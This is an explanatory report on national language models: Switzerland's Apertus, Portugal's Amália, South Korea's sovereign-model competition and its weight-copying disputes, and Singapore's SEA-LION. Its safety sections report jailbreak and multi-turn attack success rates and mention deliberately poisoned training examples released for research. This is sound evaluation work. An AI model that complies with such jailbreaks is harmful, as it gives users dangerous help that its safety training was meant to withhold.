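Opt-outs seem to have had little effect on quality. EPFL cites a study by the project's leaders that found virtually no loss on everyday tasks and general knowledge. Filtering by licence lowered scores more. For instruction training, the team also dropped data whose licences were unclear or ruled out commercial use. In a trial with the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average over 13 tests from 44.3 to 41.7 percent. On MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, the score fell from 53.8 to 39.1, and under stricter marking from 51.3 to 25.3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept the lower scores for the sake of compliance.

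The team also tried to stop Apertus from reciting its training text. It used a variant of the usual loss, called the Goldfish loss, which leaves out about one token in fifty:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σ G_i log p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Here G_i is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens with G_i = 1. The model still receives the omitted tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, so when it recites a passage, it tends to diverge from the original at those tokens. A hash (a fixed function) of the 50 preceding tokens determines whether a token is omitted, so an identical passage has the same gaps every time it appears.

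To test this, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, between 1 and 128 times in the training text. Given the start of a planted passage, the models produced continuations that overlapped with the original no more than they did for books that were not planted. But if two web pages break the lines of a poem differently, the hash puts the gaps in different places, and the model can learn the whole poem from the two copies together. The models largely reproduced 22 of 10,672 passages, all from widely copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution.

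Personal data is harder to control after release, because copies of a model keep whatever they have memorised unless users update them. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in the web text, but its method does not detect names. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for the newer version, the developers handle deletion requests by updating their filters and publishing new weights at least twice a year. They urge users to download the update every six months.

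### Adapting EuroLLM to European Portuguese

Portugal has just over 10 million people, and most Portuguese text online is Brazilian. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team replaced the last phase of EuroLLM-9B's pretraining with its own data mix. The mix had 40 billion tokens from EuroLLM's original mix, 60 billion more with longer documents and code, 1.4 billion of synthetic long texts, and 5.8 billion, only about 5 percent of the total, from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. To select the archive text, the team started with 195 terabytes of pages, removed Brazilian domains, duplicates and personal data, and kept only text of high or medium quality. The team also raised the model's maximum sequence length from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

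The team then trained the model to follow instructions, using data that was roughly a sixth Portuguese. Much of the Portuguese data was machine-translated or generated by Google's Gemma 3 27B, which the team considered the best open model for European Portuguese. A linguist also curated 200 examples on grammar, spelling, idioms and wordplay.

The Amália project received an initial €5.5 million from Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan, and more than 60 researchers and students took part, according to The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model*. The article calls the licence open but doesn't name it. Planned uses include a teaching assistant, a museum guide, a service for citizens and decision support for the navy. Funding runs to the end of 2027.

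The table gives Amália's results from the March 2026 report, before the public release. For the first column, the models were told to write European Portuguese, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how European their Portuguese was in 200 conversations. For the second, the models completed 70 sentences by choosing between a European and a Brazilian word, such as "comboios" or "trem" for trains, so guessing would give 50. The exam questions are multiple-choice and come from Portuguese national exams.

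| Model | European Portuguese in conversation | European word chosen | National exams | Portuguese linguistics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amália 9B | 95.9 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 43.6 | 52.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 70.5 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 38.5 | 52.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 28.1 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 38.6 | 66.7 | 31.3 | 68.0 |
| Gervásio 8B | 24.7 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 31.1 | 67.3 |
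| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3 | 21.4 | 81.3 | 51.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 28.6 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 77.6 |

Amália is clearly the best at writing European Portuguese, although EuroLLM was already far ahead of most others. Gemma 3 comes close when told which variety to use, but it usually picks the Brazilian word in the word test, which gives no such instruction. The test has only seventy sentences, but the difference is large. Gervásio, an earlier Portuguese project that only fine-tuned Llama 3.1, does no better than Llama, which fits the view that fine-tuning alone is a poor way to teach a language.

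The Amália report's introduction goes too far in calling the model superior to similarly sized models on the European Portuguese benchmarks. Qwen 3, a slightly smaller model that mostly writes Brazilian Portuguese, beats Amália by 14 points on Portugal's school exams. Qwen 3 also leads on the linguistics questions, which Amália's developers wrote.

### What the safety tests covered

The Swiss team did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Retraining can remove refusals from a model whose weights are published, so the team left filtering to whoever puts the model into a product. Instead, it used classifiers to remove from the pretraining data the 5 percent of web text rated most toxic in each of nine languages, but it did not filter the other 1,800 or so languages this way.

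The main safety results are in English. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on subjects such as weapons and cybercrime, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model had an attack success rate of 10.3 percent for direct requests and 36.2 percent for requests with human-written jailbreaks. Llama 3.3 70B did worse, at 24.7 and 41.6 percent. EuroLLM-9B did much better, at 3.4 and 6.6 percent, so being open and European does not explain Apertus's weakness against jailbreaks.

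The team also used LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark, but found faults in it, and tested several high-risk scenarios by hand. One concern was propaganda in languages that few other models can write. Hernández-Cano and colleagues concede that their testing did not cover all the languages in the training data. Instruction training alone used 149 languages. The card for version 1.5 lists two multilingual safety tests (MultiJail and PolygloToxicityPrompts) and WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, but leaves the scores to a later technical report.

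Simplício and colleagues tested Amália in European Portuguese, using translations of three English sets of unsafe prompts. They graded the answers with Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier rated the answer unsafe or "controversial".

| Model | Multilingual AdvBench | Simple Safety Tests | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amália, after instruction training | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
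| Amália, final | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Apertus 8B | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.4 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

The last stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, more than halved the attack success rate. The data for this stage included a safety set written for the Portuguese cultural context, whereas the safety examples in the earlier stage were in English or a mix of languages. The rates may be low partly because the team used the same model, Qwen3Guard, to grade the answers and to select some of those earlier examples.

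The team used only the unsafe questions from the XSTest benchmark, leaving out the harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the results can't show whether Amália refuses too much. The tests also don't cover Brazilian Portuguese or the other languages EuroLLM supports. The released model accepts images, but the March report includes no safety tests of image input.

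Apertus 8B had an attack success rate of 35.2 percent on HarmBench and at most 4.4 percent in the Portuguese tests. HarmBench is mostly jailbreaks and the two teams used different graders, so the figures are not comparable and don't show that the model is safer in Portuguese.

### What each route buys

| | Apertus 70B, first release | Amália |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None, apart from Mistral's tokenizer | EuroLLM-9B |
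| Pretraining by the project itself | 15T tokens | 107B tokens |
| Training compute for that | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Website opt-outs | Applied retroactively, as of January 2025 | No such filter described for the archive text |
| Other models used to write or grade training answers | Llama, Qwen | Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and others |
| Main language of safety tests | English | European Portuguese |

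Amália's pretraining used about a thousandth as much compute as Apertus's. Its three training stages together took some 26,000 chip-hours on machines lent by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. By comparison, an EU award gave TildeOpen, a European model with 30 billion parameters, two million hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that uses different chips. Amália needed less compute partly because EuroLLM's developers had already trained the base model on about four trillion tokens, which took some 37 times as much compute as Amália's additional pretraining. A second country can adapt the same base model without repeating that work.

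Because Apertus was trained from scratch, its developers had far more control over the data than the Portuguese team did. The Apertus developers could decide in 2025 to exclude a website's text from the model entirely, while the Portuguese team controlled only the 107 billion tokens it added to an existing model.

Outsiders can audit both models unusually well. For Apertus, they have the scripts that rebuild the training data, intermediate versions of the weights, and the code for training and evaluation. A publisher can check whether its site was filtered out, and a researcher can repeat the memorisation tests on the planted passages. The team also published the small set of deliberately poisoned examples it had added for research, so anyone building on Apertus knows about them. Rerunning the whole training would still take thousands of chips for months. Amália's adaptation needs little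 enough computing for a well-equipped university to repeat it. An audit of everything Amália learned must also cover EuroLLM, which is possible because EuroLLM's data and code are published, according to Simplício and colleagues.

A model trained from scratch can still pick up behaviour from other models. The Swiss team used five Llama and Qwen models to generate many of the answers for Apertus's last training stage. A grader built on Llama scored answers on ordinary topics, while Qwen3-32B scored answers on contested topics against the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles on matters such as neutrality, privacy and preventing harm. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, over 90 percent of those with an opinion agreed with each article, but Apertus learned the charter through Qwen's scores. This is a mild form of distillation, and the training data of Llama and Qwen is not public.

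Amália's team started from EuroLLM's pretrained model, so Amália inherited less of EuroLLM's safety training than it would have from the chat version. But the team did reuse safe answers from EuroBlocks, a EuroLLM project dataset, which may be why Amália's attack success rates after instruction training were almost the same as EuroLLM's.

### The objection that national models are soon outclassed

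Critics argue that small national models are behind general multilingual models at release and then fall further behind. Apertus's own figures support the first part. On MMLU, the 70-billion version scored 69.6 percent, compared with 87.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 86.6 for Qwen2.5-72B. On school mathematics it scored 77.6, against 94.8 and 88.6. It also scored lower than both on the team's own questions about Switzerland, with 67.2 percent against 74.3 and 70.0. In *Apertus tested*, heise online praised the model's transparency but did not think it could compete with the leading ones. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that an engineer at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

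Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, is an exception. Apertus translated between German and six written varieties of Romansh better than Llama 3.3 did, but its translations into Romansh were still weak. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reports a clear improvement since then, with help from a translation system run by the language's umbrella organisation.

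Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is to provide trustworthy, transparent AI for others to build on, not to compete with frontier models. Oleg Lavrovsky, Apertus's community lead, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models. The article notes that the four million downloads may not reflect real use.

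This reply is convincing for users who need to know what a model was trained on. AI Singapore gave that reason for choosing Apertus as one of its base models, and EPFL researchers used Apertus in an open framework for medical models. The reply is weaker for Ticino's confidential translations, because the canton could run Gemma or Qwen on its own machines with the same privacy. Apertus would have to translate better than those models, and Artificialy's internal tests suggest that it often does between the national languages. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but had not yet used it for clients. The newer version was better but still trailed commercial models on Liip's main criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer.

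Amália's developers have a similar defence, since they designed it as a component for public services and not as a rival to ChatGPT. It leads Gemma 3 in written European Portuguese, but the lead is modest when the user asks for that variety, and a newer general model could close it.

The Swiss are keeping Apertus up to date by continuing to train the same model. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after pretraining the larger model on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion. For the larger model, this took about an eighth of the original compute. Apertus 1.5 can process images and audio and handles contexts of up to 262,144 tokens, four times as many as before. Artificialy still finds it behind other open-weight models at tasks that require several independent steps. Version 2.0 should follow in 2027. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public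 computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that not everyone agrees with that allocation.

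## South Korea's national model competition and the dispute over what counts as home-built

South Korea made training from scratch a condition of state support for its national models. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition in which teams build models with government help and the ministry drops the weakest after each evaluation. The models are meant to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage.

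### The models and the help behind them

LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) explains that Korean developers had mostly kept to models with tens of billions of parameters because they lacked chips and data centres. The programme gave them chips to build larger models. LG also used data from a public agency under the ministry for its instruction training.

SK Telecom trained its second model, A.X K2, under a ministry grant, using 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or some 860,000 chip-hours. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team had a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than it had the computing time to use, so it selected the most useful text and pretrained on 8.2 trillion. The developers of the first Jais, by contrast, had too little Arabic text. SK Telecom's own crawl of the Korean web produced 1.37 trillion tokens, more than twice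 the amount of Arabic text used for Jais 2.

The three teams still in the competition have published the weights of their first- and second-round models. The table draws on their technical reports, including *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), and on the model cards for LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* and Upstage's *Solar Open* and *Solar Open 2*. LG published the compute figure for K-EXAONE. The other compute figures are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb, counting only the "active" parameters used for any one token.

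| Model | Total parameters | Active | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 519B | 33B | 10T | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Apache 2.0 |
| A.X K2 | 688B | 33B | 8.5T | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | — |
| K-EXAONE | 236B | 23B | 11T | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Custom |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750B | 37B | — | — | Apache 2.0 |
| Solar Open | 102B | 12B | 19.7T | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Custom |
| Solar Open 2 | 250B | 15B | — | — | Custom |

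All of the models handle Korean and English, and most cover other languages. K-EXAONE first supported six languages and now supports ten. LG rebuilt its tokenizer for the first K-EXAONE, so that each token holds 29 percent more Korean text than with the old tokenizer.

LG's first licence for K-EXAONE let users modify the model and use it commercially, but they needed a separate agreement to distribute it commercially and had to begin the name of any derivative model with "K-EXAONE". The licence is nominally irrevocable, but LG can end it after a breach and demand written proof that the user has destroyed every copy. It also forbids reverse engineering the model's structure or underlying ideas, and LG could try to use this clause against outsiders who examine the weights. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0, without these terms.

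### Two accusations about Chinese weights

The teams presented their first models in December 2025. On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. That would have broken the competition's central rule. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which are learned factors that a network uses to rescale its internal signals.

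Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's full training record. It also faced a complaint that it had taken another model's source code and manipulated the licence. Digital Today reports that the company said it had reused openly licensed code for running the model, that this was common practice, and that it had since corrected the credit's wording.

The accusation against Naver concerned the vision encoder in its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. Critics found that the encoder's weights closely matched those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. Naver did not claim to have trained the encoder. It told reporters that the encoder was a kind of tool and that the company could switch to its own later (The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards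 for Proprietary AI Models*).

### What comparing weights can prove

Both accusations relied on cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of weights, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated lists whose values scatter evenly around zero. LayerNorm weights do not scatter around zero. They are mostly positive in many models, and this alone makes the score high. If two unrelated lists both have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, their cosine similarity is about

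m² / (m² + s²)

For two unrelated lists with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the score comes to 0.99. A standard deviation of 0.18 gives 0.97, about the figure Ko reported for Solar Open. Sionic AI later made the same objection to its own analysis in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains that a score of 0.99 is meaningful only if it is higher than the scores of other pairs of models.

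The evidence against Naver was better because it included the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing the lists. The correlation would be about zero for the two unrelated lists above. Large weight matrices are also more informative than LayerNorm weights because their values centre on zero. Two unrelated matrices with a million entries each typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.001, so a score of 0.9 across many such matrices is nearly conclusive evidence of a common origin. Investigators still need release dates and licences to establish who copied whom and whether the copying was allowed.

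A low similarity score proves much less than a high one. A developer can reorder the units inside a layer without changing how the model behaves, and a simple comparison will then miss the match, though software can often recover the original order. A long period of further training also moves the weights away from their starting values. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights, because the new model learns from the other model's outputs instead of copying its weights.

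Upstage's training record was therefore a more useful reply than another similarity score would have been. A series of saved versions of a model that starts from random weights and improves gradually is hard to fake, and an outsider with enough chips can rerun a short stretch of the training to check it.

### How the ministry ruled

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that LG ranked first overall. SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. NC AI had missed the benchmark threshold, while Naver had passed it but failed on independence because its encoder used weights from a Chinese model. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* quotes the ministry's reasoning that using open source is normal, but that a developer of an independent model must initialise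 and train the weights itself.

The written standard is stricter. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* lists technical, policy and ethical criteria, and the technical one requires a team to use its own architecture, data and training process. A.X K2 would have difficulty meeting a strict reading of that criterion, because it uses two attention designs that DeepSeek published, much of its English text comes from a collection released by Nvidia, and SK Telecom generated some of its training data with other developers' open models. It still passed the next round. In practice, whether a team counts as independent has depended on the origin of its model's weights, and teams can train on foreign models' outputs without being eliminated.

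LG and Upstage both started their second-round models from their own first-round weights. LG made K-EXAONE deeper and wider and then continued pretraining, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar start from Solar Open. The two companies' claims to independence therefore now depend on how they built the earlier models.

Professors interviewed by Digital Today disagreed about the ruling. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought it was predictable because the state wants to use these models in core national infrastructure, but he asked for more concrete criteria. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that the right to modify and run a model independently is what matters, regardless of who trained it.

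Kyung-jeon Lee's argument is persuasive if the fear is that a foreign supplier will cut off access. A licence such as Apache 2.0 rules out revocation, a possibility that The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* raises for the encoder. The ministry's rule makes more sense if the aim is to keep the skill of building such components in Korea, or to know what went into them. Naver built its own encoder within months and presented it in June 2026, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, as part of a much smaller model for military use.

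### The second round and the plans for a third

The ministry had meant to eliminate only one team in January, so it opened a call for a replacement. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all declined, and many in the industry thought the risks of trying again outweighed the benefits (The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026)). The place went to Motif Technologies, a startup that had not been selected in 2025.

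On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three. An (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*, gives the scoring:

| Category | Maximum points | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The ministry had considered separate points for building from scratch, but these categories already add up to 100.

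Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside measure that combines many benchmarks, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry defended its weighting and promised a final decision within 15 days.

Motif could have led the benchmarks and still finished last, because it could have gained at most 4 points over the fourth-placed team there and lost up to 7.4 in the other two categories. But the index shows much larger gaps between the four models than the ministry's benchmark scores do, so the choice of tests and how the ministry converted results into points may have mattered as much as the category weights.

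How close the teams are to the 95 percent target depends on the test. By LG's own figures, K-EXAONE 2.0 reaches 95 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. It reaches 68 percent on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, and 49 percent on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so K-EXAONE 2.0 is probably further behind the best closed models. K-EXAONE 2.0 is three times the size of the first K-EXAONE but scores slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. Woo-hyung Lim, who co-leads LG AI Research, told An and Seo (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*, that the gains might look modest but that LG could not catch up using small models alone.

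Even in Korean, the national models don't always outscore foreign ones. On KMMLU-Pro, which tests professional knowledge in Korean, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 69.1, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 77.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 80.5. In SK Telecom's tests, A.X K2 scored 80.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 78.4. The two Korean developers' results for Qwen3.5 differ by a point, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that A.X K2 is better.

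The government shares these doubts. On the day of the second-round results, Money Today (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were so far behind the frontier. By late September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation, though the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, insisted the project would continue. As of October, the ministry planned to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that it was unclear how the government would divide the work between the two programmes.

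### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the first ruling. Its enforcement decree limits the main safety duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Companies responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

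All the first-round models in the table fall far below this threshold. The largest figure, for A.X K1, is one-fiftieth of it. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like K-EXAONE 2.0, would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach it. The EU's comparable threshold is a tenth as high, and these models would fall below that too.

Other duties depend on how a company uses AI. It must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label the output. Its duties in "high-impact" fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending also include risk management and human oversight. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic product on Solar Open could therefore have more duties under the Act than a developer that only publishes weights.

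The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. A company that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem.

The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. These thresholds suit hosted services such as ChatGPT. A small foreign developer that only publishes weights has no service revenue and cannot count its users, so it could have wide influence in Korea without needing a representative.

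The Act neither exempts open-weight models nor adds duties for them, even though a developer ordered to fix a model cannot recall copies already released.

### Korean-language safety tests

Because the models fall below the Act's threshold, most of the evidence about their safety comes from their developers' own tests. LG built a benchmark, KGC-Safety, with 2,260 test cases covering 226 kinds of risk. Some cases are plain questions, while others involve adversarial prompts, longer conversations or languages other than Korean. LG wrote five criteria for each kind of risk, and an answer that violates any of them counts as unsafe. LG used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the answers.

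The table shows the percentage of answers that were safe with reasoning switched on. WildJailbreak is a public set of jailbreaks and other prompts created outside LG.

| Model | KGC-Safety, Korean topics | KGC-Safety, all | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 86.3 | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.5 | 66.2 | 85.5 |
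| EXAONE 4.0 (LG's previous model) | 60.7 | 58.0 | 62.8 |

K-EXAONE leads on LG's benchmark, KGC-Safety, but not on the public one. It did far worse on another test, ROK-Fortress, scoring only 60.9 according to the model card for K-EXAONE 2.0. The new version scores 89.5 on ROK-Fortress and 99.8 on KGC-Safety, which leaves almost no room for further improvement on KGC-Safety.

The Korean topics include territorial disputes, discrimination against North Korean defectors and propaganda that violates the National Security Act, which bans praise of North Korea. LG based the criteria on the constitution, Korean statutes and what it calls verified historical consensus. Some criteria are reasonable checks of fact, such as whether an answer denies that defectors are South Korean citizens. Others measure whether a model's answers follow a particular state's view of what people may say, as do parts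 of the Arabic benchmark used for Jais 2.

SK Telecom's test is closer to a real attack. Its staff wrote or collected 224 adversarial prompts in Korean. Of these, 78 percent are conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. GPT-5 judged the answers, and the table shows the attack success rate in percent.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1 | 33.9 |
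| A.X K1 | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1 | 40.6 |

Most of these attacks succeeded against A.X K1, which anyone can still download. A.X K2 resists them much better, but it is nearly three times as vulnerable when it reasons before answering. For requests involving malicious use, the attack success rate rises from 15.8 to 52.6 percent. The training data may explain part of this, because safety examples made up about 2 percent of the non-reasoning examples in the main round of instruction training but only about 0.5 percent of the reasoning ones. Reasoning does not weaken safety in every model, since GLM-5.1 is less vulnerable when it reasons.

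The test counts an answer that fails to follow the instructions as a failed attack, so a model that follows instructions poorly can look safe. It also includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether A.X K2 refuses too much.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) uses HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE 3.5 to represent Korea, and both are older than the models in the competition.

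## Southeast Asia: SEA-LION and the choice of a foreign base model

Singapore took the opposite approach to South Korea. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models from scratch in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It has since built on other developers' weights.

### How the base model changed

The second version started from Meta's Llama 3. For the third, AI Singapore adapted both Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that general models did acceptably on tests derived from English but worse on regional tests. AI Singapore chose Gemma 2 because it had the best multilingual scores, and Llama to show that its method also works on a weaker base.

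| Version | Base model | Text added in continued pretraining | Languages in that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 200B tokens | 11, including English and Chinese |
| v4 (Gemma) | Gemma 3 | About 500B | 11, including English and Chinese |
| v4 (Qwen) | Qwen3-32B | About 100B | 7 |
| v4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | None | — |
| v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 150B | English and at least 11 regional languages |
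| v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5B | "Multiple" |

The figures for version 4 come from *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival regional model.

AI Singapore switched to Alibaba's Qwen as a base model for SEA-LION in November 2025. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation. Qwen3 already covered 119 languages and dialects. Leslie Teo, who heads AI products at AI Singapore, said in Computer Weekly that the collaboration would make SEA-LION more representative of the region. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* gives a practical reason for the choice, which is that the model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

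AI Singapore has continued to use American models, although TechNode's headline suggests a clean break with them. Version 4 also came in an edition based on Google's Gemma, which was trained on about five times as much added text as the Qwen edition. For version 4.5, the team skipped continued pretraining and did only the later stages of training, according to the model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. In September 2026, it adapted another American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

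*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) argues that adapting an existing model can greatly improve its performance in regional languages without the expense of training a new foundation model. Continued pretraining of the 120-billion-parameter version took about 187 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 6,000 chip-hours. By comparison, SK Telecom used about 860,000 chip-hours to train A.X K2.

The last stage of training for version 4.8 was a form of distillation. SEA-LION writes an answer, and a much larger Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters then gives its own probabilities for each token. Training reduces the gap between the two, measured at each position as

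D = Σ p_S(x) log [p_S(x) / p_T(x)]

Here p_S(x) is the probability SEA-LION assigns to token x, and p_T(x) is the probability the larger model assigns to it. D is large when SEA-LION assigns high probability to tokens that the larger model rates as unlikely. SEA-LION generates the answers itself, so the corrections apply to mistakes it actually makes. As a last step, AI Singapore merged the results with Nvidia's own chat models.

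### Results on SEA-HELM

AI Singapore maintains the main regional benchmark, SEA-HELM, as well as the models it ranks. Native speakers help plan and build the tests, and the questions are written in the target language where possible and otherwise carefully translated. A score of 0 means a model does no better than random guessing. The current version covers seven languages and averages each model's results over eight runs.

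| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano | SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

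Burmese and Tamil account for more than 60 percent of the larger model's gain, though its average across the other five languages still rises from 63.7 to 71.3. The smaller model gained much less, although it received over four times as much new text. The abstract of *SEA-LION-v4.8* gives the smaller model's starting score as 46.06, but that is the score of a newer Nvidia model that AI Singapore merged in at the end. The smaller model scores 4.7 points higher than its actual base, Nemotron 3 Nano, but slightly lower in Thai.

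Ng and colleagues report an average of 69.35 for their Gemma-based version 3 model and 55.33 for Gemma 2. That 14-point lead is larger than the lead on any of the individual scores they list, so they probably calculated the two averages differently. The lead is between 2 and 6.5 points on language tasks and between 6 and 10.5 on instruction following. In multi-turn conversation, Gemma 2 is ahead in Indonesian and Thai. *SEA-HELM* (2025), which also tests Filipino, gives the version 3 model 63.2. This score isn't comparable with version 4.8's, which is almost the same, because the benchmark has changed too much since then.

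Version 3 kept its English skills, whereas Latam-GPT seems to have lost general skills. A quarter of the added text was English, and the Gemma-based model averaged 35.4 on six English tests, against 28.9 for Gemma 2. About four points of the gain come from a mathematics test, where Gemma 2's score of 0.2 looks more like a problem with answer format than an inability to do mathematics.

### What a derivative inherits

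The vocabulary is the clearest inheritance from the base model. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer because changing it would have meant changing the weights that read and produce tokens. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. The team believes this holds back performance in Burmese and Tamil, but it has not trained a version with a new vocabulary to measure the effect on scores. Tamil still made a large gain despite the poor tokenizer.

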